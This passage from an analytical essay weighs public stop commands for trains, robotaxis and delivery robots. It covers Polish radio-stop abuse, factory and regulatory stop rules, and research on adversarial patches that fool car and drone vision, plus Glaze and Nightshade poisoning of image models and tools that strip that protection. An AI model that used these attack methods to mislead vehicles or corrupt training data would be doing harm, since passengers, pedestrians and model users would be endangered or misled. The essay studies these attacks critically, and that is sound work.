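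The radio stop exists for dangers like the one at Podstolice station, where signals let a train onto a track that another train was waiting to leave in the opposite direction. The trains stopped 67 meters apart, according to an investigation published by the European Union Agency for Railways (2023). The driver of the arriving train did not use the radio stop, so the incident isn't an example of it saving anyone. But a driver in that position has a few seconds to warn everybody nearby, and any check that delayed or blocked a genuine warning could lead to deaths.

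The openness also allowed misuse. On Friday, August 25, 2023, somebody sent false signals near Szczecin. CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland* reports that more than 20 trains stopped at about 11:30 p.m. and traffic resumed at around 2 a.m. Railway staff also heard the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin on their radios. Over the weekend, false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023).

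On the Sunday, police arrested two men in the eastern city of Białystok, one of them a serving police officer. Prosecutors charged them with offences including causing an imminent danger to land traffic, and they faced up to eight years in prison (Notes from Poland, 2023). By 1 p.m. on the Tuesday, false signals in four provinces had stopped another 25 trains, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*.

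Polish officials and security experts disagreed about what had happened. A deputy interior minister thought it was an attempt to destabilize the country before an election. The cybersecurity site Niebezpiecznik thought most of it was probably a prank, and objected to the word "hacking" because nobody had to break into anything. Both could be right about different incidents, since saboteurs and pranksters can equally easily use a system without authentication.

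Ireneusz Merchel, who ran the company that manages the tracks, defended the system, saying it had prevented many dangerous events, though he gave no number. He said unwarranted stops were fairly common but never affected safety, and that they delayed passenger trains by between less than a minute and about 15 minutes. The delays near Szczecin were evidently much longer, perhaps because someone kept sending the signal.

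Merchel's claim that such stops never endanger anyone looks weaker after a later case. Poland's internal security agency (ABW, 2025) reported that officers caught a 57-year-old man in Wrocław on April 3, 2025, as he tried to stop another train. He had been stopping trains on the city's bridges for more than a year, and ABW said this risked a large-scale disaster. Location may explain the disagreement, because passengers can get off a train much more easily in a station than on a bridge.

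Merchel estimated that replacing the old radios would cost about 200 million zloty (roughly $50 million), much of it payable by the train companies. Poland had promised to upgrade its railways by 2025, but in January of that year the Polish Ministry of Infrastructure (2025) told parliament that a digital system was in place on about 1,600 of roughly 13,800 planned kilometers of line, and that it could not give a completion date. In the meantime, the track company was replacing 500 old radio sets, looking into a signal that would be harder to imitate, and reporting every false stop to the police, the railway guards and the radio regulator. RailwayPRO's *Poland completes installation of GSM-R on the Central Railway Line* reports that the company put up the last radio mast on one of the country's most important routes.

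### The brake links on American trains

In the United States, a device at the front of a train communicates by radio with one at the back, which can apply the brakes there. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in July 2025 that the authentication on this link is weak. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), an attacker could send brake commands that stop the train suddenly or cause the brakes to fail.

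The flaw affects every version of the system. CISA knew of no attacks that had used it, and it can't be exploited from far away. The Association of American Railroads is working on equipment to replace the devices.

American railroads never meant outsiders to have this power, so the case offers little evidence about whether the public should have a stop command. It does show what can go wrong with the channel that carries such a command. Poland's radio stop can only make a train brake, so the worst an impostor can do is halt trains in a bad place. If a weakly protected link also affects whether the brakes work, an impostor could do much more harm than a false stop would.

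### Distance, traceability and the danger of standing still

Someone who puts a cone on a car has to walk up to it, and can stop only one car at a time. The activists could see whether anyone was inside and, if so, let the car pass. Whoever sent the signals near Szczecin stopped more than 20 trains and probably saw few of them.

To account for this in the earlier inequality, suppose that each false stop halts *n* vehicles and does harm *C* to each. The right to stop then does more good than harm when *p* is greater than *nC*/(*B* + *nC*). Suppose preventing a collision does 1,000 units of good and delaying a train does 1 unit of harm. Then *p* must exceed only about 0.1% if each false stop delays one train, and about 2% if each delays 20. On these invented but not absurd numbers, Poland's open system was worth having even if 49 of every 50 signals were false. That may be why the railways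 put up with the abuse for so long. But if a false stop leaves a single train on a bridge, and that risk counts as 500 units of harm, *p* must exceed a third.

Requiring people to be present limits how much one person can do, but it doesn't make anyone kinder. Fulop's attacker was close enough to see three frightened people, and he kept hitting the windows. Being close also put him within reach of them, which using a radio signal would not have done.

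People who attack or stop vehicles are sometimes caught. In 2025 prosecutors in San Francisco charged a man with felony vandalism after four documented attacks on Waymos, Barmann reports. But the man in Denver was still unidentified after some 30 incidents, even though the cars were covered in cameras. Tracing a radio signal can be even harder. The man in Wrocław stopped trains for more than a year, and it took ABW several months to catch him, with help from military counterintelligence, the cybercrime police and the radio regulator.

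Stopped robotaxis can do a great deal of harm, even when nobody stopped them on purpose. They froze across San Francisco during a power outage in December 2025. On July 4, 2026, according to a letter from the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, they got stuck in traffic lanes as the fireworks ended and brought key streets to a standstill. Lurie wants Waymo to prove that its cars can keep people moving before it deploys them at such events, and California now has rules on how emergency officials can direct the cars. In Austin, an empty Waymo stopped under a railroad crossing gate, just short of the tracks, as a train went past, and someone who wanted to cause trouble could have done so by standing behind it.

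The harm also depends on who can end a false stop. In Poland, the dispatcher and the driver talk by radio as soon as a train halts, and if they find no danger, the train moves on within a few minutes, as Merchel explains in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*. Fulop was on the phone with Waymo's staff throughout the attack. They knew the stop was protecting only the attacker, but company policy required them to wait for him to step away.

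## How could a public stop command be protected from abuse?

A stop command that anyone can use will attract some of the same abuse that robotaxis and Polish trains have. How much harm that abuse does depends on who may give the command, whether that person must be present, whether the machine stops immediately, how long it stays stopped and who can restart it. Factories have standard answers to most of these questions, although their machines work among trained staff.

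### The factory emergency stop

The main international standard for emergency stop buttons is the International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015). Under this standard, a single human action must trigger the stop, with no password or key needed. The stop must override everything else the machine is doing, except protective functions such as releasing a trapped person.

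Factories can be this open because they are also required to make sure nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. Designers therefore have to keep the harm from a false stop (*C* in the earlier inequality, *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*) low in advance, so that a worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine doesn't hesitate.

An emergency stop lasts until someone resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. The instructions must tell staff to inspect the machine before resetting it. A button normally stops one whole machine. Designers deciding how much equipment it should control must consider how much of that equipment a person can see and whether she could recognize a danger there. A shroud or careful placement reduces accidental presses. ISO also treats the button as a backup to guards and other safeguards, never as a substitute.

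A factory worker also risks much more by misusing a stop control than a stranger on a sidewalk does. If she halts the production line for fun, her colleagues will probably see her do it, and she may lose her job.

### Europe's rules outside the factory

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires an emergency stop on most machines, in wording close to ISO's. It applies from January 2027, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026).

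The regulation doesn't cover robotaxis because Europe approves motor vehicles under separate rules. It probably covers delivery robots and humanoids, since it defines machinery as almost any powered assembly with moving parts, wherever people use it. But its section on stopping doesn't apply to the "travelling function", the part of a machine that moves it from place to place. A delivery robot sold in Europe therefore doesn't seem to need a button that stops it driving, and a humanoid might need a stop button for its arms but not for its legs.

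An autonomous machine that travels must either stay in a zone with guards around it or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles. On a public sidewalk, only detection is practical. Where relevant, a remote supervisor must also be able to stop the machine, restart it or send it to a safe position, and the machine may not operate while this supervision is switched off. So in Europe, the power to stop a delivery robot belongs mainly to the operator's staff.

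A European government might face a legal obstacle if it required an emergency button like Japan's, because member states may not keep a compliant machine off the market for reasons the regulation already covers. It could try putting the requirement in its traffic law instead, since the rules on travel do not affect road traffic regulations.

Relying on detection also means relying on software. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a warehouse forklift whose AI braking fails to recognize a man stepping out from behind some boxes. They report that in May 2026 the EU removed machinery from the rules for high-risk systems in its AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, so they may not arrive until 19 months after the regulation starts to apply.

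In the United States, regulations for robots in public spaces vary by city and responsibilities are often unclear, according to a study by the standards body ASTM International and three partners. The Robot Report's *Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (2026) introduces the study.

### Stop powers for officials in California and Auburn

California has given officials unusually detailed powers over driverless cars. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, took effect on July 1, 2026, and covers "emergency response officials", including police officers, other first responders and emergency dispatchers.

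When an official phones a robotaxi company's emergency line, the statute requires an employee who knows what the cars are doing to answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a voice link that reaches such an employee just as quickly. The employee must be able to immobilize the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. Companies don't have to install a manual override, but if a car has one, police officers and firefighters must get access to it and training in how to use it.

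Officials can also clear an area by sending the company an emergency geofencing message, which marks where its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet, though the cars may take longer to get out. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate the closure.

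San Francisco's power outage in December 2025 shows why officials wanted a deadline for companies to answer the phone. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. The new rules don't prevent every blockage. They had been in force for three days when Waymos blocked key streets after the July 4 fireworks.

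Ordinary people can't use these powers directly, but dispatchers count as officials, so a pedestrian can call 911 and ask the dispatcher to have a car stopped or moved. That takes two phone calls, which is too slow to help someone in front of a moving car.

The rules have other gaps. The statute exempts commercial trucks over about 10,000 pounds from the voice link and override provisions, although the state opened its roads to driverless trucks in the same set of regulations. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, suggests that federal vehicle rules might supersede the voice link requirement.

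Under a 2022 ordinance in Auburn, Washington, the city's emergency responders owe the operator nothing if they have to disable, block or deactivate a delivery robot to protect the public. The ordinance gives residents no such protection, so a wheelchair user who broke a robot would have to rely on the common-law privilege of self-help.

Auburn requires every robot to display a phone number and an email address on its side. The operator must monitor both continuously while any of its robots is out, and must remove a robot within an hour of learning that it is blocking a sidewalk or creating a hazard. An hour would have been far too slow for Emily Ackerman in Pittsburgh. Auburn also sets no deadline for answering the phone. Adopting California's 30-second limit would be an obvious improvement, if operators could afford the staff.

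### Presence and authentication

If only officials may issue a stop command, the company must be able to verify that a command came from one. California's statute lets officials send a geofencing message by any common means of communication, but it doesn't say how a company should check that the message is genuine. An official who wants to start sending these messages must notify the company, which has 30 business days to explain how to send them. The two could presumably agree on a way to verify them then.

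The phone line is harder to protect. The California DMV requires each company to publish a plan that explains how first responders should deal with its cars, and the plan must include the emergency number. Knowing the number therefore doesn't prove that a caller is a first responder. The employee who answers has to judge within seconds whether the caller is really a firefighter, and a strict check could delay a real one.

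California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that its cars meet industry standards for resisting "false vehicle control commands". It is unclear whether this covers a forged message that leads the company to send its own cars a genuine order. A forged closure would at least do less damage than Poland's false radio signals, because the cars would drive away instead of halting.

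A stop button on the robot itself does not need authentication because it stops only one machine, and only someone close enough to see what the machine is doing can press it. A traffic cone placed on a robotaxi has the same limits. A phone app that let anyone stop any robot would have neither limit. The European Union requires remote-controlled machinery to respond only to signals from its intended control units, and an app for the general public would make every phone one of those units.

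A stop button that requires physical presence excludes some people. Someone watching from an upstairs window can't reach it, and neither can someone the robot has pinned against a wall. A phone number on the robot could help the person at the window if the number is large enough to read.

### Halting at once or moving aside first

ISO 13850 allows a machine either to cut power to its moving parts immediately or to slow down under control and cut power once it is still. A risk assessment determines which is safer. For a delivery robot moving at walking pace, the difference in stopping distance may be a few inches. A two-legged humanoid usually needs power to keep its balance, so an immediate cut could drop it on the person who pressed the button.

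Under both ISO and EU rules, an emergency stop must not create new dangers, and it may trigger other protective movements. A humanoid could therefore crouch before its power goes off, and a robot that has caught someone's foot could back away.

Moving a car to a safe place takes longer than stopping it in its lane and depends on equipment that may be failing. California requires that remote staff be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its lane. Companies there must also describe how a car with a serious fault will get a safe distance from traffic, as far as practicable.

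It would be sensible for a sidewalk robot to halt at the first press of its stop button and move aside only after a separate request. If a single press did both, the robot might start moving again while someone's cane was under a wheel. The request to move should go to a person who can see the surroundings. European Union rules already allow remote supervisors to stop, restart or move a machine only when they can see its movements and working area, directly or through cameras.

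### How long a stop lasts and who can lift it

In a factory, the person who resets a stopped machine is usually nearby. A delivery robot's staff may be miles away. If its stop button also required a reset in person, one prank could leave the robot blocking a curb cut for an hour. This would be a bigger problem for a wheelchair user trying to get past than for the company.

In California, an official who closes an emergency zone to autonomous cars must now say at the start how long the closure will last, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and may extend it. An earlier draft from the California DMV (2025) would have kept cars out until the agency that closed the area let them return. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the DMV agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

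If a busy official forgot about a closure, the draft would have kept streets closed to robotaxis long after the fire was out, while the final rule could let cars return while firefighters are still working. The draft seems safer for a large fire, but an automatic time limit is more attractive for a sidewalk robot because a forgotten stop leaves the robot in people's way.

A stop should perhaps last until a human reviewer has looked through the cameras, rather than for a set time, because a robot that restarts after two minutes may still have someone under it. The operator would have to provide the reviewer within a fixed time. The reviewer also needs the authority to end the stop, which Waymo's staff lacked during the attack on Doug Fulop's car.

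### Logs and penalties

California companies must now report every time a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and needs a human driver, in person or remotely, to move it. The California Assembly Transportation Committee says the state previously learned of such cases from social media and the news. Each report covers how long the car was stuck, what the company tried, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railroad tracks. These figures should help estimate *C*. They will be less useful for *p*, the share of stops that are warranted, because the committee's list of required details doesn't include whether a person caused the stop or why.

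Auburn requires operators to give the police all video and logs of an incident within 24 hours if it involved an injury or at least $1,000 of damage. Most false stops would fall below that threshold. Under a European regulation, some machines that learn must keep data on their safety-related decisions for a year, but only so that authorities can check compliance. The regulation gives an injured pedestrian no right to see this data.

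A log helps to deter abuse only if someone can identify the abuser. Suppose that a prank is worth *g* to the prankster, that the chance of catching him is *d*, and that the fine is *F*. The fine should deter him if

*dF* > *g*

To deter a prankster for whom the fun of halting a robot is worth $20, the fine has to exceed $2,000 if the police catch one prankster in 100. About $100 is enough if they catch one in five.

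The size of the fine matters because honest people will worry about it too. A woman who thinks there is a 2% chance that someone will mistake her for a prankster faces an expected loss of $40 with the $2,000 fine and $2 with the $100 fine. The larger fine might make her hesitate when ISO's designers want her to press without thinking. A law could reduce this problem by punishing only people who knew there was no danger.

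Catching more pranksters probably means recording everyone who presses the button. Delivery robots already carry cameras, so this would be easy, but it would also give companies and the police a list of people who object to robots. Deleting the pictures after a few days, and releasing them only when an operator reports deliberate abuse, would reduce that danger but not remove it.

### Three designs for the same sidewalk robot

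A delivery robot could have a button that anyone can press to halt it until an employee arrives and resets it, as in a factory. In a second design, the same button halts the robot and calls an employee, who looks through its cameras within 30 seconds and then releases it, drives it aside or leaves it where it is. A third design has no button, and only police officers, firefighters and dispatchers can have the robot stopped.

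| Design | Speed | Likely abuse | Who is left without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open button | Immediate | Pranks, protests and theft of deliveries, with long stops | Anyone whose way a stopped robot blocks |
| Button plus operator review | Immediate stop, review within 30 seconds | Repeated short stops; staff who release robots too readily | Anyone nearby if the network or the staffing fails |
| Officials only | Probably minutes | Impersonation, or unjustified stops by officials | Most people whose danger lasts only seconds |

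Suppose that in one month 20 people have a good reason to stop a robot and 80 others would press a button without one. Each warranted stop prevents 100 units of harm, and each false stop causes one unit of harm for every minute it lasts. With the open button, if an employee arrives in 10 minutes, the warranted stops prevent 2,000 units of harm and the false ones cause 800, a net benefit of 1,200. If the employee takes the full hour that Auburn allows, the false stops cause 4,800 units of harm, more than the warranted stops prevent.

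With operator review, the 80 false stops last half a minute each and cause 40 units of loss in total. Suppose the reviewers also mistakenly release the robot in two of the 20 warranted cases, so that the harm still happens. The gain is then 1,800 minus 40, or 1,760 units. That is 560 more than the open button achieves with a 10-minute wait, or 5.6 more per press, so the reviews are worthwhile if each one costs less than 5.6 minutes of a robot's delay. If officials arrive in time for only one of the 20 emergencies, the third design prevents 100 units of harm, even with no false stops.

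These numbers are invented, and different ones could favor another design. False stops of a fast vehicle would do so much harm that it might be best to give only officials the power. But for a slow robot, review would also have let Ackerman summon someone who could drive it off the ramp, an advantage the arithmetic leaves out.

Operator staff who review stops have a conflict of interest, because their company wants its deliveries to arrive on time. A city could require the company to keep video of every stop its staff lifted, and could check a random sample. If someone keeps pressing the button, it is probably better for the company to accept the delay and call the police, because a robot that ignores him after the third press may also ignore a person who really needs it to stop.

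The operator may also fail to answer, as happened when Waymo's phone line was overloaded during the outage. If the robot then restarts by itself, it could hurt someone, but if it stays locked, it could block a ramp all evening. Two of Han and colleagues' interviewees wanted a way to disable robots temporarily, which could help here. If nobody answered within 30 seconds, the robot could release its wheels on level ground so that someone nearby could push it off the ramp. A passer-by could push a knee-high robot, but a person in a wheelchair could hardly move a 500-pound one alone.

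## Do adversarial patches and poisoned images protect people?

An adversarial patch exploits a weakness in image-recognition software, so unlike a stop button, it works without the manufacturer's help. Artists exploit a similar weakness by altering their pictures before posting them, so that AI models trained on the pictures learn the wrong thing. Patches have mostly failed against commercial cars but have worked on some drones. The artists' tools are popular, but researchers keep finding ways to remove the protection.

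### Why a small pattern can fool a classifier

An image classifier scores each possible label by combining many small pieces of evidence from the picture. Suppose a picture consists of 150,000 numbers, and changing any one of them by an amount too small to notice moves the score for "stop sign" by 0.0001. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they would typically move the score by about 0.04 (0.0001 times the square root of 150,000). If every change pushes the same way, the score moves by 15, which could easily change the label even though a person would see no difference. Real classifiers are more complicated than a sum, but they often respond to small changes in roughly the same way.

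A camera would blur faint changes, so a printed patch changes a small area strongly enough to outweigh the real evidence around it. People tend to ignore an odd sticker on a sign, but it can affect a classifier's output unless developers have trained the classifier to ignore it.

To coordinate the changes, an attacker needs to know whether each one raises or lowers the score. That differs between models, since two models may recognize stop signs equally well using different features. Researchers call a test "white-box" if they know the inner workings of the target model and "black-box" if they don't. A member of the public is nearly always in the black-box position, so she has to use a pattern made for another model and hope it also works on the target.

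Sunlight, distance, viewing angle and printer ink also alter the pattern before the software processes it. The software in a car or drone usually combines many frames, and often data from other sensors, before the machine acts.

### Tests on commercial cars

Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017, with a printed sticker that made a classifier mislabel the object beside it. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to make a classifier misread a stop sign. A year later, Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé showed that a person holding a printed patch could escape software that detects people. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

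Most of this research used academic models, so it was unclear how well the attacks would work on cars people buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. They recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from the software, including Eykholt's, and made two versions of each. Then they drove the cars past altered stop signs and speed limit signs on an empty rooftop parking lot. Two of the cars could detect stop signs and three could detect speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack version, car and sign, and they tried each combination three times.

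The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car's stop-sign detection. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models the attacks were not designed for. The reported rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would succeed. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while Eykholt's, with a reported rate of 18.9%, was one of the two that succeeded.

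Wang and colleagues think one reason is that the cars remember signs. Three of the four cars needed only a second to register a sign, and then kept it in memory until they had driven past the spot, even if the researchers had taken the sign away a minute earlier. A pattern that hides a sign therefore has to work throughout the car's approach. If a car has *k* independent chances to detect the sign, and the pattern defeats each with probability *s*, the sign stays hidden with probability

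*s*ᵏ

If a car has six independent chances to detect a sign, a pattern that works 90% of the time hides the sign for the whole approach about 53% of the time, and one that works 60% of the time does so about 5% of the time. Real chances aren't independent, because a pattern that fails at 20 meters may also fail at 15, but repeated chances still greatly reduce an attack's success. On academic models, the three attacks had an average black-box success rate of about 39% by the usual measure, and about 13% once Wang and colleagues accounted for the system's memory of signs it had already detected.

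Memory makes the opposite attack, creating a false sign, easier because a car that mistakenly detects a stop sign for a moment may remember it. For one published method, Wang and colleagues put the black-box success rate at about 64% for creating a false sign and 12% for hiding a real one. Their road tests covered only attacks that hide signs, so the results are less reassuring about attacks that could cause a false stop.

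Three attempts per combination is also a small number, since an attack that works one time in five would fail all three about half the time. The tests took place on sunny afternoons at 5 miles per hour, in cars whose sign recognition mainly informs a human driver, so they offer little evidence about robotaxis, which have more sensors and no human driver. The low average also understates the risk for the one vulnerable car, whose stop-sign detection failed every time against two of the attacks.

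### Patches against driving software and drones

*Off the Rails* (2026) describes simulated patch attacks on four programs that plan a car's path. During one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four planners, while a random pattern left collision rates unchanged. Across many drives, the patch had much less effect on one planner, whose collision rate stayed at or below 3.7%. But that planner did badly when the researchers altered its images digitally, so the low rate doesn't mean it is safe from attack in general.

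*Beyond Crash* (2026) reports that patches can also steer a vehicle. On a physical test platform, they turned the steering by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left or 13.1 degrees to the right, compared with almost zero without them. So researchers who have prepared for that kind of software can sometimes use a patch to control what a machine does next. Neither experiment used a commercial car, and Wang's results give reason to doubt that the patches would work as well on one. Even if they did, making a car swerve or crash would not help a pedestrian who wants it to stop.

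Commercial drones have resisted adversarial patterns less well than commercial cars. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes umbrellas printed with patterns that make a drone following a person by camera fly closer. In white-box tests, the best patterns drew the drone in every time. Only one pattern worked on commercial drones, but it worked on all three models tested, with ten flights per model. A DJI Mini 4 Pro came within range of a net gun in six flights and never crashed. Two lighter drones did crash, the DJI Neo in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight. Ten flights are too few to give precise rates, but they show that products on sale have this weakness.

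Xie and colleagues suggest that people could use the umbrella to defend themselves against a stalker's drone, and acknowledge that criminals could use it against a police drone. But the umbrella draws the drone closer, which gives it a better view of someone who wants privacy. To end the filming, she would then have to catch the drone or knock it down, which US federal law forbids. The researchers told the manufacturers about the weakness, so an update may eventually make the umbrella useless to both stalking victims and criminals.

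### What Glaze and Nightshade are meant to do

A University of Chicago team led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao has made two free tools that apply the same idea to the pictures developers use to train AI models. One of them, Glaze, defends against style mimicry, in which someone further trains an existing image model on one artist's work until it can produce pictures in her style. Glaze makes small changes to a picture so that a model learns a different style from it. In an example on the Glaze website, a realistic charcoal portrait might look unchanged to a person, while a model processes it as something like a Jackson Pollock.

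Nightshade alters a picture to change what a model learns about the picture's subject, a technique computer scientists call poisoning. Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* gives the example of a model learning to see a cow as a handbag. If enough altered pictures of cows get into the training data, the model may draw cows wrongly for all its users.

According to MediaNama (2024), the developers say they want "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" rather than break models, because AI companies can ignore artists' opt-out requests without consequences. A company that has to check and clean every picture it takes may find it cheaper to buy a license. Large rights holders could benefit too. *Nightshade* (2023) suggests that Disney might poison its pictures of Cinderella and coordinate with other companies that poison other subjects.

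*Glaze* (2023) reports that in the developers' tests, the tool still worked after somebody had smoothed the picture, and against a method that can copy a style from a single image. The paper also notes that mimics can use work an artist posted before Glaze existed. An established painter with hundreds of unprotected pictures online therefore has less to gain than a newcomer.

The artist Zakuga told Scientific American that treating one picture with the tools can also take hours and that she sometimes notices the changes, which she called a "necessary sacrifice". Many artists seem to agree, since people have downloaded the two tools more than 13 million times, according to LightBox Expo's *Ben Y. Zhao*. The number of downloads doesn't show how often the protection works, though.

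### How long does the protection last?

In 2024, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, by Hönig, Rando and colleagues, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, against a method for removing their protection. The Glaze team repeated the test and confirmed that the method removed much of the protection from the first version of Glaze and some from the second. They objected that it also degraded the pictures, especially faces and textured art, and announced a more resistant version.

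*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that detects protected pictures and removes the protection. In tests, it detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no ordinary ones. At that rate, about 20 of every 100,000 poisoned pictures would get through. Nightshade was designed to work with few pictures, so a handful might still matter. But people would need to put far more poisoned pictures online to have the same effect.

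*Nightshade* argues that detection would still help artists, because a company that can recognize poisoned pictures may leave them out of its training data, which is what the artists asked for. This is a good answer to a program that only detects the poison, but a much weaker one to LightShed, because a company that can clean a picture cheaply has no reason to leave it out or pay for a license. Foerster and colleagues have kept LightShed for research, but they have shown that such a program can be built.

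A company might not need a specialized tool to remove protection from images. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary image-editing models can remove many kinds of protection. The models succeeded in eight case studies covering six protection schemes, and were better at removing the Mist scheme than LightShed, a tool built to remove such protection. The researchers also tried and failed to design protection that would survive their method. Newer and larger models were generally better at removing protection, so the problem will probably get worse for artists as AI improves.

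Glaze's developers call it "not a permanent solution" on their website and say they hope it will help artists until laws catch up. The site lists two known attacks, but not LightShed. In their reply to Hönig and colleagues, the developers compare Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though criminals regularly find ways around them. They expect artists to update the tool and treat their pictures again.

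The comparison with antivirus software fails for pictures that are already online. Updated antivirus software protects a computer from then on, but an artist can't update a copy that a company downloaded last year. Pleimling and colleagues likewise say that a defender has only one chance to protect an image. The developers' argument is better for new work, since each version of Glaze may protect a picture for a while, and someone who wants to copy an artist this month may not bother to remove the protection.

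### Who gets hurt when it works?

The same basic technique can be used for protection or attack. The umbrella that draws in a stalker's drone would also draw in a drone that police are using to follow a suspect. Designers choose which error to cause, and a pattern made to cause collisions is hard to defend. But even a pattern with a harmless purpose can be dangerous in the wrong place. A shirt that hides its wearer from a surveillance camera could also hide her from a car that uses similar software to detect pedestrians. A robotaxi's other sensors would probably still detect her, and a pattern made for one model often fails on another. But a shirt that works on many cameras is also more likely to work on the car.

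| Use | Who may suffer if it works | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern worn to avoid a camera | The wearer, if a car doesn't detect her; people whom the camera would have protected | The camera identifies her, and she may never know |
| Pattern on one's own license plate | Victims of a driver whom police can't trace; a stranger, if the software reads her number instead | The camera records the car as usual |
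| Pattern aimed at a vehicle | Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers | The vehicle carries on, perhaps toward the person who expected it to stop |
| Glaze or Nightshade | Developers and users of the model | The model learns from the picture |

A private defense against license plate readers can quickly affect other people. In the United States, more than 130,000 AI-powered cameras read license plates, according to Michigan Public's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). Benn Jordan, a musician and engineer, developed a plate pattern to confuse them. The Decoder reports that Jordan cites a case in which police held a family at gunpoint after a plate reader error, and the family later received $1.9 million. The case is a strong argument against trusting plate readers, but it is also a reason not to make them misread more plates, since the wrong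 number may belong to someone else.

Glaze puts nobody in physical danger, and a company can avoid it by leaving the artist's pictures alone. Nightshade is a little harder to defend, because some of the people who use a poisoned model had no part in taking the pictures. But the harm to them is minor, such as a badly drawn cow. The company can also prevent that harm by training only on pictures it has permission to use, whereas a driver has no similar way to avoid a patch on a road sign.

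### Masks, plates and computer crime

Hiding a license plate from cameras has been a crime in Florida since October 1, 2025. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025) bars drivers from putting material on or around a plate that interferes with "the ability to record any feature or detail" on it. This used to be a traffic infraction. A driver who does it knowingly now faces a $500 fine and up to 60 days in jail, according to WIOD's *New License Plate Law Imposes Stricter Penalties For Obscured Plates* (2025). The penalties are higher for selling a device that obscures plates, and using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest is a felony.

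A court may have to decide whether Jordan's pattern is illegal in Florida, where Carscoops warns it could send a driver to jail even though people can still read the plate. The camera's photographs show a legible plate, so a driver could argue that the camera recorded every detail and only the software failed. But the statute also forbids interfering with the "detectability" of those details, and a prosecutor would probably say that this includes detection by software.

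The statute covers plates and vehicles, so it wouldn't apply to O'Rourke, a protester who, according to Michigan Public, blocked a plate reader with a sign on the end of a rake. He stands in plain view, and the camera works again when he leaves. But while he is there, he also keeps the camera from recording a driver fleeing a crash, which a pattern on his own car would not do.

States have a better reason to require readable license plates than readable faces. A driver can kill someone and be miles away in minutes, and the plate may be the only way to trace the car. Laws against masks generally apply to covering the face. France has banned face coverings in public places since 2011, with some exceptions. In 2024, Nassau County in New York made it a crime to wear a mask in public to hide one's identity, except for reasons such as health or religion. A patterned shirt leaves the face bare,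 so it should be legal under both laws. Eyeglasses or makeup that fool software but not people are a harder case, particularly where the law depends on whether the wearer meant to hide her identity.

Computer-crime law doesn't clearly cover adversarial patches. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who knowingly transmit information and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorization. A prosecutor could argue that holding a pattern up to a robotaxi's camera counts as transmitting information. The defense could reply that the defendant never connected to the car's computer and damaged nothing in it. An artist who poisons her images would have a stronger defense, because she posted them on her own page and the company took them.

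The federal law against product tampering is a worse fit, since it covers food, drugs, cosmetics and household goods that people use up. But prosecutors wouldn't need it for a patch on a stop sign, because states already punish people who deface traffic signs. Someone whose patch causes a crash could face much more serious charges.

Copyright law might help the artists. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the Glaze team's reply to an earlier removal method, cites an article on liability for removing copyright information from a work. Glaze's pattern probably doesn't count as copyright information, because it doesn't name the artist or state any terms of use. A legislature could settle the question by making it illegal to remove such protection to train a model without a license.

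### The cost of false confidence

Foerster's colleagues at TU Darmstadt say that Glaze and Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection". How much harm this does depends on what the user would have done without the tool. Let *g* be what she gains by posting a picture, *L* what she loses if someone copies her style from it, and *r* the chance that the tool prevents this. Posting is worthwhile if

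*g* > (1 − *r*)*L*

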